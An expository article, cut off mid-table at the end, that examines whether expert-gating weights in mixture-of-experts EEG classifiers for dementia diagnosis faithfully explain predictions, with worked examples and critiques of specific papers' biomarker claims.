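# Expert-gating weights as explanations in clinical EEG classifiers

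## EEG diagnosis models, expert gates and faithful explanation

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Clinicians use it to investigate seizures, sleep and coma, among other things, and researchers have trained neural networks to sort recordings by diagnosis, for instance to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. Some of these models divide the work among several smaller networks, called experts, and give each expert one range of EEG frequencies or one group of electrodes. A gating network computes a weight for each expert, and the model uses these gate weights to combine the experts' outputs. Because each expert has a label familiar to clinicians, such as "theta" or "frontal", researchers often read the weights as an explanation of the diagnosis, and sometimes as a finding about the disease.

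### What a scalp EEG records

An electrode on the scalp picks up the summed activity of millions of cortical neurons that lie in parallel and fire in synchrony, according to StatPearls' *Normal EEG Waveforms* (2025), an online reference for clinicians. The resting rhythm at the back of an adult's head mostly stays below 50 microvolts. Each channel records the difference in voltage between two points, usually an electrode and a reference such as the earlobe, so the signal attributed to one electrode depends partly on the laboratory's choice of reference.

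Most laboratories place EEG electrodes by the international 10–20 system. A technician measures the head between four landmarks (the bridge of the nose, the bump at the back of the skull and a point in front of each ear) and marks positions at steps of 10 or 20 percent of those distances. The standard set has 19 scalp electrodes. The letters in each electrode's name give its region: Fp for frontal pole, F for frontal, C for central, T for temporal, P for parietal and O for occipital. Electrodes with odd numbers are on the left, those with even numbers are on the right, and those with a "z" are on the midline, so O1 sits over the left occipital lobe. A model with one expert per region must group these electrodes, and grouping them by letter is an obvious choice.

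The label, however, names a place on the scalp, not a source in the brain. Electrical activity spreads passively through tissue to electrodes some distance away, which *A revised glossary of terms most commonly used by clinical electroencephalographers* (Kane, Acharya and colleagues, 2017) calls volume conduction. Kane and colleagues warn that neighbouring electrodes such as Fp1 and Fp2 are so close that activity from one side of the head can affect the signal on the other. Eye blinks, heartbeats and muscle contractions also add voltages from outside the brain.

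### Frequency bands and slowing

EEG readers sort waves by frequency, measured in hertz (Hz, cycles per second), into bands named after Greek letters. The table below gives the clinical limits from Kane and colleagues, except for beta, which uses StatPearls. It also gives the limits that Ding, Zilverstand and colleagues (2025) chose in *Variational Mixture of Graph Neural Experts for Alzheimer's Disease Recognition* for a model with one expert per band.

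| Band | Clinical limits (Hz) | Limits in Ding and colleagues' four-band model (Hz) | Where it is typical in healthy adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.1 to under 4 | 0.5–4 | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4 to under 8 | 4–8 | Drowsiness and light sleep |
| Alpha | 8–13 | 8–13 | Relaxed wakefulness with eyes closed, at the back of the head |
| Beta | 13–30 | 13–45 | Wakefulness, over the front and centre of the head |
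| Gamma | above 30 to 80 | no separate band | Sensory processing and cognition |

These borders are conventions and vary between sources. StatPearls ends theta at 7 Hz and alpha at 12 Hz. The "beta" expert in the four-band model receives a range that a clinician would divide between beta and gamma, and Ding and colleagues also ran a five-band version that splits this range at 25 Hz. *Functional analysis within latent states* (2025), a study of EEG spectra, denies that the usual bands correspond to functionally distinct kinds of brain activity. A weight on "beta" therefore applies to whatever frequencies the authors gave that label.

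The usual measure of how much activity a band contains is its power, which grows with the square of the wave's amplitude. As *Traumatic Brain Injury Detection Using Electrophysiological Methods* describes the calculation, software computes the power spectrum at an electrode and adds up the contributions of the frequencies inside the band. Dividing by the total gives relative band power:

$$r_b = \frac{P_b}{\sum_{b'} P_{b'}}$$

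Here $P_b$ is the power in band $b$, and the relative powers of all the bands sum to one. Ding and colleagues' experts start from features of this kind.

In Alzheimer's disease, the EEG spectrum shifts towards low frequencies, a change clinicians call slowing. Summarising earlier studies, Ding and colleagues describe more delta and theta power, less alpha and beta power, and a correlation between this shift and cognitive decline. Slowing is not specific to Alzheimer's disease. Ding and colleagues also attribute it to frontotemporal dementia, and StatPearls treats a slowed alpha rhythm as an indication of generalised cerebral dysfunction, whatever the cause. A drowsy healthy volunteer may also produce a recording that looks slow, because theta and delta rhythms appear in most normal adults only during drowsiness or sleep (*How to Read an EEG*, 2021). At the Taipei hospital that supplied one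 of Ding and colleagues' two datasets, technicians watched for drowsiness and prompted patients to stay awake.

### How a mixture of experts combines its parts

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published in 1991 by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, introduced the mixture of experts to reduce interference. When a single network learns several different subtasks, the adjustments that help with one tend to disturb the others, which slows learning. Their system has several expert networks and a gating network that sets how much each expert counts for a given case.

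Suppose a model has $K$ experts, perhaps one per frequency band. Expert $k$ turns its input into an output $y_k$, such as a score for Alzheimer's disease. The gating network reads its own input, which in Ding and colleagues' model consists of the features of all the bands together, and computes a score $s_k$ for every expert. A function called softmax converts these scores into gate weights:

$$g_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

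The weights are positive and sum to one. The model's output is then the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k \, y_k$$

Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* gives both formulas in this form, and the experts and the gating network train at the same time.

A softmax weight measures an expert's score relative to the other experts' scores. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for delta, theta, alpha and beta give weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If theta's score rises from 1 to 2, delta's weight drops to 0.44, even though delta's own score hasn't changed.

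A sigmoid gate removes the competition. It passes each score separately through

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

and so gives every item its own weight between 0 and 1. The same four scores yield about 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.50, and raising theta's score changes theta's weight alone. Sigmoid weights need not sum to anything in particular, and all of them can be high together. Gates of this type suit the weighting of individual channels or time segments, which is how Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, use them. A value of 0.5 means something quite different in the two designs: from a softmax gate with four experts it is twice the even share, while from a sigmoid gate it is simply the midpoint of the scale.

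Designs also differ in how many experts contribute to a prediction. The weighted sum above blends all of them, but a model can instead use only the few experts with the highest scores and skip the rest, which saves computation. A skipped expert has no effect on that prediction, whereas an expert with a softmax weight of 0.08 still contributes. The 1991 paper already contains both ideas. It treats the weights during training as the probabilities that a selector would pick each expert, with only one picked at a time, and it averages the experts' outputs by weight when scoring the finished system.

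If training compares only the experts' blended output with the right answer, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave. *Mixtures of Experts*, a lecture by Hinton, one of the 1991 authors, contrasts this cooperation with a training rule that encourages specialisation by comparing each expert with the target separately. An expert trained to cooperate may not offer a diagnosis that makes sense by itself.

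The EEG models divide work among experts differently from the original 1991 design, in which all the experts received the same input and their division of labour emerged from training. Jacobs and colleagues tested that design on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Some experts came to specialise in one pair of similar vowels and some in the other pair, while the rest ended up with weights of practically zero. The researchers identified each expert's role by plotting the experts' decision lines. In an EEG model with band experts, the designer decides before training which frequencies each expert receives. The weights look easy to interpret because each already has a name, but that name describes the expert's input and doesn't show what the expert has learned to do with it.

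Gate weights can have a clear meaning. In one of Jacobs and Jordan's experiments, a simulated retina showed one of nine objects at one of nine places, and the system had either to identify the object or to locate it. The gating network received only a signal indicating which task to perform. In every simulation, the simplest expert, a single-layer network, took over locating, and a larger expert took over identifying. Jacobs and Jordan knew in advance that a single-layer network could solve the location task, so they had an independent standard for judging how the experts divided the work. Nobody has such a standard for how a network should diagnose dementia from EEG.

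### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model relies on an input to the degree that changing or removing that input would change its output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the output depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would misreport the basis of every decision.

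Human approval therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could already tell how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. A neurologist who knows that Alzheimer's disease is associated with EEG slowing will find a high weight on the delta or theta expert reassuring in a patient with suspected Alzheimer's. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it would look just as good if the model were using something else. Conversely, if a model exploits muscle activity, a faithful explanation would identify muscle activity, and a clinician would rightly find that medically unconvincing.

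Jacovi and Goldberg write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to verify, and they want such models to face the same tests as any other method of explanation. They anticipate the kind of argument designers sometimes make, that a gate differs from an explanation produced afterwards because its weights help compute the prediction. Wang and colleagues, who favour building gates into EEG models, accept the need for verification in their own field. A gate can be sparse and stable and still apply the same pattern to every recording, in which case it has selected nothing specific to the patient.

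Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to lose some information, so they ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input. That seems the right standard for gate weights. Four or five weights cannot describe everything a network does with a recording, but they might still rank the bands correctly for most patients.

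### From a gate weight to a claim about disease

Suppose the weights calculated earlier, with 0.61 on delta, come from the recording of a patient whom the model classifies as having Alzheimer's disease. Three statements about this case are easy to confuse.

The statement "the delta expert got a high weight" describes a number inside the model. Anyone with access to the model can check it by reading that number, without further evidence.

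Saying that a model relies on delta activity means that its prediction would change if that activity were different. The expert's weight alone does not show this, because an expert with a high weight might still return nearly the same output for every recording. Even large changes in its input would then hardly affect the prediction.

"Delta is abnormal in Alzheimer's disease" is a statement about people, and researchers investigated it by comparing patients with healthy controls long before these models existed. It can be true even if a model doesn't use delta, because a model that detects the loss of alpha power may gain little from also detecting the increase in delta. A model can also rely heavily on a band for reasons unrelated to the disease. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines increase beta activity (StatPearls). If more patients than controls in a dataset took them, a network could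 learn to detect the drug's effect, classify the dataset well and put a high weight on its beta expert. That weight might then explain the model faithfully but mislead readers about dementia.

Inferring a biomarker from gate weights takes two steps, and each needs its own evidence. The first step goes from a high gate weight to the claim that the model relies on a frequency band. The second goes from that reliance to the claim that the disease alters the band.

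## How EEG papers read gate weights as evidence

Ding and colleagues take both these steps. They call their model the Variational Mixture of Graph Neural Experts (VMoGE), and much of the paper's medical argument depends on its gate weights. One of their four research questions is whether the weights track cognitive test scores and age-related changes in the EEG, and so provide biomarkers of dementia progression. Other researchers have built quite different gates into EEG models, and only some interpret the weights.

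### From four bands to one prediction

VMoGE works on recordings from 19 electrodes. Ding and colleagues remove artifacts automatically, cut the signal into six-second pieces and separate each piece into delta, theta, alpha and beta bands. A feature extractor then produces 768 numbers per electrode for each band.

Each expert receives one band's features and treats the electrodes as a graph, with links of varying strength between them. A graph network updates each electrode's features using those of the electrodes linked to it. The word "variational" refers to what happens next: the expert describes each electrode by a mean and a spread instead of fixed values, and a penalty during training pushes strongly linked electrodes towards similar descriptions. The expert then averages over all $C = 19$ electrodes:

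$$\bar{z}_k = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} z_{i,k}$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is expert $k$'s description of electrode $i$. A small network converts the average into the expert's score, $y_k$.

The gating network receives the features of all four bands joined together, written $H'$. A learned function $f$ condenses them, and learned parameters $w_k$ turn the result into a gate score for each expert:

$$s_k = w_k^{\top} f(H')$$

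A softmax then turns these into one weight per band for the weighted sum of the $y_k$. Because $H'$ contains every band, the weight on the delta expert can rise in response to the alpha features. The classification loss compares only the blended score with the correct label, so VMoGE's experts learn to work in combination. Ding and colleagues also treat each pair of groups as a separate two-way problem. A healthy volunteer's recording may therefore receive different weights when the alternative is Alzheimer's disease than when it is frontotemporal dementia.

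### Cohorts and accuracy

The first cohort comes from a public dataset of 88 older people, of whom 36 had Alzheimer's disease, 23 had frontotemporal dementia and 29 were healthy. Their recordings, made with eyes closed, last 12 to 14 minutes on average. The dataset includes scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of cognition on which lower scores mean greater impairment. The average score was 17.75 for the Alzheimer's group, 22.17 for the frontotemporal dementia group and 30 for the healthy group.

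The second cohort consists of 123 people from Taipei Veterans General Hospital. Clinicians had graded them on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), where 0 means no dementia and higher numbers mean more severe dementia. Fifteen people had a rating of 0, 84 had a 1, and 24 had a 2 or higher. Each person contributed three ten-second segments.

On the public dataset, VMoGE reached an AUC of 0.89 for healthy versus Alzheimer's, 0.78 for healthy versus frontotemporal dementia and 0.79 for Alzheimer's versus frontotemporal dementia. The best of the ten comparison models reached 0.85 on the first task. Ding and colleagues kept each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. They point out that some studies of the same dataset report accuracies above 95% after putting segments from one person in both sets.

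The Taipei results are weaker, with AUCs of 0.67 for CDR 0 versus 1, 0.73 for 0 versus 2 and 0.65 for 1 versus 2. Even if the gate weights explained a classifier with an AUC of 0.65 perfectly, a reader would learn little from them about how dementia progresses, because the classifier has captured little of it.

The choice of band limits also affected performance. When Ding and colleagues split their wide beta band in two, the AUC for healthy versus Alzheimer's fell from 0.89 to 0.79, while the AUC for CDR 0 versus 2 rose from 0.73 to 0.78. An interpretation of the four weights therefore depends on how the spectrum was divided.

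### Band weights as signs of disease

The gate gave much higher weights to delta and theta than to alpha and beta when the model distinguished healthy people from Alzheimer's patients. Ding and colleagues connect this to the slowing of the EEG in Alzheimer's disease. Alpha had the highest weights for healthy people versus patients with frontotemporal dementia, which they take as a sign that changes in the alpha rhythm help identify that disease. The weights were more even when the model distinguished the two dementias, with delta, beta and alpha weighted somewhat higher than theta. They conclude that a combination of slow and fast abnormalities best separates the two.

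The Alzheimer's result has some value as evidence because the gate's agreement with the earlier literature was not built in. The gate learned to weight delta and theta more heavily under a training objective that rewards correct classification and does not favour slow rhythms.

However, the test is easy to pass because slowing involves all four bands. If the gate had favoured alpha, researchers could have explained the result equally well as detection of the lost alpha rhythm. A high weight on beta would have fitted the decline in beta. The known physiology of Alzheimer's disease therefore rules out very few patterns of weights, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the gate has found the right one.

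In the Taipei cohort, Ding and colleagues report that the weights on theta and alpha increased further at CDR 2, and they attribute the increase to the growing prominence of slow-wave activity. But their own scheme classes only delta and theta as slow waves. They nonetheless describe an overall shift towards delta and theta as dementia becomes more severe.

### Regional weights without a regional gate

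Ding and colleagues also report weights by scalp region. They group the 19 electrodes into frontal, central, temporal, parietal and occipital regions and present a value for each band in each region, as heat maps and head maps. For healthy versus Alzheimer's, the theta value is 0.377 in the occipital region, 0.353 in the parietal region and 0.415 in the temporal region. The alpha value is 0.375 in the occipital region and 0.335 in the parietal region.

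The gating equation cannot produce these regional values by itself. It gives one weight per band for each input and has no term for individual electrodes. Each expert has also averaged over its electrodes before its score enters the weighted sum. A value such as 0.415 for theta in the temporal region must therefore come from a further calculation, but Ding and colleagues give no formula for it where they present these values.

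The three theta values above add up to 1.145, so they cannot be shares of theta's single weight divided across regions. They might be shares among the four bands within one region, for instance if someone fed the gate the features of temporal electrodes alone. The values would then describe how the gate behaves on incomplete inputs of a kind it was never trained on. Alternatively, they might combine each band's weight with the size of the features at each electrode, so a region could score highly simply because its features are large. A clinician would need to know which calculation produced the map before drawing conclusions from it.

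The interpretation is also less precise than the reported decimals suggest. Ding and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with changes in parietal and occipital networks, although its highest value is in the temporal region. Alpha has raised values at the back of the head in this pattern, but its band weight for the same comparison is lower than those of delta and theta. Both results could be true if alpha scored low elsewhere on the scalp, but without the formula, readers cannot check whether the regional values and band weights are consistent.

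In the Taipei cohort, the regional values do not move steadily towards slow rhythms. Beta scores highest in most regions for CDR 0 versus 1. For CDR 0 versus 2, delta leads in the central region and theta at the back of the head. Beta leads again for CDR 1 versus 2, with 0.526 in the temporal region and 0.522 in the central region. Ding and colleagues infer that slow waves best distinguish normal cognition from severe dementia and that beta helps to separate adjacent stages. That may be right, but the model performed worst on CDR 1 versus 2.

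### From a correlation to a biomarker

The most direct link between the weights and patients is a set of correlations in the public dataset. Ding and colleagues tested whether the weight on each band varied with age or MMSE score, and report four significant results:

| Comparison | Weight on | Correlated with | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vs Alzheimer's | Alpha | Age | 0.300 | 0.0431 |
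| Frontotemporal dementia vs Alzheimer's | Beta | Age | −0.313 | 0.0341 |
| Healthy vs Alzheimer's | Delta | MMSE score | −0.336 | 0.0226 |
| Healthy vs Alzheimer's | Beta | MMSE score | 0.303 | 0.0404 |

The delta expert tended to receive more weight in people with worse cognition, and the beta expert in people with better cognition. Each correlation accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. In the comparison between healthy people and people with frontotemporal dementia, no weight varied significantly with age. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that age has little effect on the features the model learned.

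EEG papers generally treat a higher gate weight as greater diagnostic value. For example, they conclude from the first correlation that alpha is more useful for diagnosis in older people. But the weight is the factor by which the gate multiplied the expert's score, and it need not match how accurate that score was. A more direct test would be to measure how well the alpha expert separates older patients from older controls and compare that with its performance in younger people.

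In the results, the correlation of 0.303 is between MMSE score and the weight on the beta expert. In the discussion, Ding and colleagues repeat the coefficient and p-value but describe them as a relation between beta power and cognitive performance, which turns a finding about the model into a claim about the brain. Beta power is a property of the recording, whereas the network computes the gate weight from all four bands. A recording with very little beta activity could receive a high weight on the beta expert because the absence of beta is informative. The correlation with the weight therefore doesn't establish a correlation with power, which Ding and colleagues could have tested directly with the band power they had already calculated.

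Ding and colleagues also draw conclusions about disease from the other correlations. They cite the one between delta weights and MMSE scores as support for delta activity as a marker of severe decline. They also suggest that beta, whose weight was higher in younger patients, could serve as a biomarker for early-onset dementia. Their evidence for both claims is the weights inside one model. Their experiments with single-band models give more direct evidence of which bands the classifier can use, but these also concern the classifier rather than the disease.

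### What other EEG gates weigh

EEG researchers were using mixtures of experts well before models of this kind. Abdulhamit Subasi's *EEG signal classification using wavelet feature extraction and a mixture of expert model* (2007) describes a seizure detector that used a wavelet transform to split the EEG into frequency sub-bands and a mixture of experts to label recordings normal or epileptic. *OneEEG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on connecting EEG to language models, lists more recent models that assign experts by task, channel or data domain.

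The table compares the gates of four recent models with VMoGE's to show how this variety affects the reading of gate weights. *GCMCG* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) decodes real and imagined movements for brain–computer interfaces. *SpecMoE* (Darankoum, Habermacher and colleagues, 2026) is a general-purpose model adapted to tasks such as seizure detection and sleep staging. *Adaptive Multi-Expert Graph Transformer for Interpretable EEG-Based Diagnostics* (Rahimimovassagh, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separates normal from abnormal clinical recordings. Outside medicine, *EEGHyena2* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) is designed to reconstruct the sentence a person is reading from their EEG.

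| Model | What the gate weighs | Form of the weights | Interpretation in the main paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMoGE | Four experts, one per frequency band | Softmax | Biomarkers of dementia |
| GCMCG | One expert per learned cluster of electrodes, plus two branches that cover all electrodes | Positive, with a sum below one | None; no values reported |
| SpecMoE | The features of three experts pretrained on different recordings | Sigmoid | None of individual values |
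| Multi-expert graph transformer | Seven experts intended for types of abnormality | Softmax | Specialisation of the experts |
| EEGHyena2 | 840 features, one per band and electrode | Sigmoid, the same for every input | A null result |

GCMCG comes closest to a model with one expert per brain region. Its regions, however, are not the lobes of an anatomy textbook. An algorithm groups the electrodes according to features that the model has learned, and also chooses the number of groups. A weight on "cluster 3" would mean nothing to a clinician without a list of the electrodes in that cluster. The gate turns the score $s_i$ of each branch into a weight as follows:

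$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator works like another branch with a score of zero that adds nothing to the output. All the weights can therefore be small at once, which is impossible with a softmax.

Chen and colleagues describe the division into regions as interpretable, and they add a training penalty that encourages the gate to concentrate on few branches, but they never report which branches it selected. Their evidence on interpretability comes from other parts of the model. In one plot, recordings of the same movement tend to lie close together. In a map of learned links between electrodes, the strongest links lie around C3 and C4, over the parts of the brain that control movement. That is a sensible result for a model of movement, but it doesn't show how the gate weighted the regional experts.

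SpecMoE computes its gate values from the recording's power spectrum, but its experts are not assigned frequency bands. Darankoum and colleagues divided a large hospital archive into three parts by patient and pretrained one expert on each. A sigmoid gate then scales each number in an expert's output separately, so no expert has a single weight to read. Replacing the power spectrum with a learned summary of the raw signal lowered balanced accuracy by about nine percentage points on a task of decoding imagined speech, and by two to three points on two other tasks. This supports the spectrum as a useful input for the gate, but it does not link any expert to a frequency. Darankoum and colleagues acknowledge that whatever specialisation their experts have results from a random division of the data.

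Rahimimovassagh and colleagues intended their seven experts for different types of abnormality, such as focal or diffuse slowing, but all seven receive the same summary of the recording. After training, the average gate weights differed between types of abnormality, which they interpreted as a sign that the experts had specialised without explicit instruction.

A simpler explanation is that the gate computes its weights from the same summary that a separate part of the model uses to predict the type of abnormality, and the training objective includes a term for that prediction. Any summary that distinguishes the types is likely to produce different average weights for them, even if all seven experts do the same thing. Removing one expert at a time would help decide between the two explanations, but Rahimimovassagh and colleagues leave this to future work. The gate also contributed little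 to accuracy. The full model reached 71.5%, compared with 70.3% for a version with a single expert.

EEGHyena2 has no band experts, but its gate has a separate weight for every band at every electrode, which VMoGE's regional maps would require. Zhou and Liu designed the gate so that readers could interpret the trained weights by band and electrode. It has 840 weights, covering eight bands at 105 electrodes. All of them started at about 0.982, and after training they lay between 0.980 and 0.985.

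Zhou and Liu call this a null result and warn against concluding that all bands and electrodes are equally informative. The sigmoid function is almost flat at the starting value they chose, with a slope of about 0.018 compared with a maximum of 0.25, so training could hardly move the weights whatever the data contained. Their independent analysis found that readers' brain activity differed on average between content words and function words, significantly so at 7 to 35 electrodes depending on the band. The signal was therefore weak but unevenly distributed, even though the gate weights were uniform. Someone who didn't have that analysis or know the starting value might easily have mistaken the flat map for a finding about the brain.

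### The case for reading the weights

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to want explanations of this kind. The usual alternative is to train an opaque network and explain it afterwards. Ding and colleagues list several studies of their public dataset that did this using heat maps, attention maps or feature-importance scores. Such methods add a second procedure, and someone then has to show that it describes the network correctly.

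Reading a gate weight requires no such procedure. The weight is the number by which the model multiplied the expert's score, so reading it involves no approximation and no further model that could be wrong. It is available for every recording without extra computation, and everyone who runs the trained model in the same way gets the same value.

Fixing the bands in advance strengthens the case. An expert designed to receive delta activity keeps that label through every retraining, and neurologists already use the label to describe recordings. Four weights are also few enough to compare with the recording itself. If the gate gives most of its weight to beta in a patient with suspected Alzheimer's disease, a clinician can check the trace for muscle activity or ask about sedatives. A weight can therefore be a useful prompt for checking, even if nobody treats it as a discovery.

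The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the general argument for such designs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could seriously harm people, and that designers should build models that are interpretable from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Diagnosing dementia is surely such a decision. VMoGE outperformed the undivided networks in Ding and colleagues' main comparison of healthy people with Alzheimer's patients, which also suggests that dividing a model by band need not reduce accuracy.

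Mixtures of experts can put this principle into practice. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) describes a model in which every expert is interpretable and an assignment module selects a single expert for each prediction, so a user can see which expert made a prediction and inspect how it works. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) extends the idea to experts from different families. The gate can put most of its weight on one family where that is enough and spread the weight across families where the data are more varied.

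These proposals require more than a readable gate. In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, the assignment module may be an opaque network, but it chooses among experts that people can inspect. VMoGE has a deep network inside each of its four experts and blends all four scores. Its gate weights show how much the delta expert's score counted, but a clinician cannot inspect that expert to see whether it responded to slow waves, an eye movement or how strongly the electrodes' signals vary together.

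The same work also reports that adding a pretrained deep network to the interpretable experts biases the assignment module, which may then choose the network over the others, so the design needs a separate first stage to decide between them. A gate's preference can therefore reflect how capable an expert already is as well as what the input contains. Rudin argues for models that people can follow from input to output, but in VMoGE they can follow only the last step, in which four gate weights multiply four scores.

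## What a gate weight determines in a prediction

That last step is simple enough to work through by hand. The examples below use two experts, one for delta and one for alpha, and a positive score points towards Alzheimer's disease.

### Weights and contributions

Suppose the gate gives a weight of 0.8 to the delta expert and 0.2 to the alpha expert. A display of the weights would suggest that delta dominates. But if the delta expert outputs 0.1 and the alpha expert outputs 3.0, the model's score is

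$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 3.0 = 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68$$

The alpha expert has a fifth of the weight and supplies 88% of the score.

VMoGE's experts output logits, which are scores that can take any positive or negative value before conversion to a probability. The softmax keeps the gate weights between 0 and 1 but does not limit the experts' outputs, so a weight alone does not determine how much an expert contributes to the prediction. The weight also does not show the direction of that contribution. If the delta expert outputs −2, a weight of 0.9 on it pushes the prediction strongly towards "healthy", but a reader who sees only the weight might conclude the opposite.

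Researchers found the same problem in language models, where a mechanism called attention combines vectors using weights that sum to one. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues that looking only at the weights neglects the vectors they multiply, and proposes measuring the length of each vector after weighting. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice as long as what a weight of 1.0 adds with a vector of length 1. In the language model GPT-2, vectors with low attention weights could be much longer than the rest.

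Percentages like the 88% above depend on the scale and on the baseline from which contributions are measured. Ding and colleagues also write their model in a second form, in which the gate averages the experts' probabilities instead of their logits. Delta's logit of 0.1 and alpha's logit of 3.0 correspond to probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.95, so the weighted sum becomes 0.42 + 0.19 = 0.61, and delta supplies 69% of it. But a probability of 0.52 hardly favours either diagnosis. If we measure each expert's contribution from 0.5 instead of zero, alpha again supplies most of the total, at 82%.

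Percentage shares stop making sense when the experts' outputs have opposite signs. With equal weights and outputs of 4 and −3, the contributions are 2.0 and −1.5, which are 400% and −300% of the total of 0.5. Reporting the signed contributions themselves would be clearer.

### The gate as a second route

In a mixture of experts, a change in one band can reach the prediction in two ways: through that band's expert, and through the gate, if the gate reads the band. Let $x_b$ stand for the features of band $b$, and suppose that only expert $b$ receives them. Differentiating the weighted sum gives

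$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_b} = \underbrace{g_b \, \frac{\partial y_b}{\partial x_b}}_{\text{through the expert}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \, \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_b}}_{\text{through the gate}}$$

The published weight $g_b$ is a factor only in the expert term. The gate term contains every expert's output, because raising one weight in a softmax gate lowers others.

*Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with mixtures of experts, derives how the output responds to a single gate score $s_j$:

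$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = g_j \,(y_j - y)$$

With a softmax gate, raising an expert's gate score moves the prediction towards that expert's output. The effect is stronger the further that output is from the current blend, so the gate has no influence when all the experts give the same output. With a sigmoid gate, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the expert's gate score is $g_j(1-g_j)\,y_j$, which doesn't involve the other experts.

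In an extreme case, a gate can give most of its weight to an expert whose input has no effect on the prediction. For example, a model might have a delta expert that outputs +1 for every recording, an alpha expert that always outputs −1, and a gate that reads only the alpha features. If a patient's weights are 0.9 on delta and 0.1 on alpha, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the model predicts Alzheimer's disease. If a change in alpha activity alone moves the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the score becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the prediction flips. The display showed "delta 90%" for the first prediction, but no change to the delta signal could have affected the score, which depends only on alpha activity through the gate.

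No trained model is likely to go this far, but VMoGE, whose gate receives all four bands, could move toward this extreme. When Ding and colleagues trained single-band versions of their model, the alpha version distinguished healthy people from Alzheimer's patients with an AUC of 0.80. The gate therefore has enough information to do some of the diagnosing itself, by choosing between experts that favor different diagnoses. The training objective does not discourage this, because it has no term for how sharply the weights respond to the recording.

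Other researchers have built such a term into a model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where each $h_i$ measures an interpretable concept and $\theta_i$ says how much it counts for this input. A mixture of experts has the same form, with gate weights in place of $\theta_i$ and expert outputs in place of $h_i$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from ordinary linear models, whose coefficients people can interpret because they are constant. Once the coefficients may depend freely on the input, they warn, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

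Their remedy is to make the coefficients change slowly, so that the network behaves like a linear model in the neighbourhood of each input. During training they penalise the quantity

$$\left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \right\rVert$$

in which $\nabla_x f$ is the network's full response to small changes in the input and $J_h$ contains the responses of the concepts. The second term is what the response would be if the coefficients stayed constant. Applied to a mixture of experts, the difference between the two is exactly the gate term in the derivative above. Increasing the penalty makes the coefficients steadier, possibly at some cost in accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes this work as pioneering for networks with coefficients of this kind.

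### Different weights, identical predictions

Even a complete record of a model's predictions may not settle what its weights are. Let $u$ be the output of the delta expert and $v$ the output of the alpha expert, and suppose the gate gives every recording the same weights. Then

$$0.8u + 0.2v = 0.5\,(1.6u) + 0.5\,(0.4v)$$

The right-hand side is a second model, in which the delta expert's outputs are 1.6 times as large as in the first and the alpha expert's are 0.4 times as large. Rescaling each expert's last layer is enough to make this change. The two models give the same prediction for every recording, but the delta expert's weight is 80% in the first and 50% in the second.

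Statisticians call a model identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for softmax gates whose weights vary with the input. In their models, each gate score is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and each expert is a piecewise linear network. Two such models with identical outputs must have the same experts and gate scores, apart from the order of the experts and a shift common to all the scores. A common shift doesn't change softmax weights, so each expert has the same gate weight in both models.

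The theorem requires that the experts within a model all differ and that the differences between their gate slopes all differ too. In the proof, setting the two models equal and multiplying out the softmax denominators leaves a sum of exponential functions, each multiplied by the difference between an expert from one model and an expert from the other. Exponentials with different slopes cannot cancel, so the experts must match. With constant weights, every slope is zero and the terms can all cancel one another, so the theorem does not apply to the 80% and 50% models above.

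Weights that vary with the input can also violate the condition. Tran and colleagues construct two models, each with three constant experts and gate slopes of −1, 0 and 1, so the differences between neighboring slopes are equal. The table below uses their construction, with numbers that make the disagreement larger. The input $x$ is a single number, and each expert outputs a probability of disease.

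| Expert | Gate score, model A | Output, model A | Weight at x = 0, model A | Gate score, model B | Output, model B | Weight at x = 0, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
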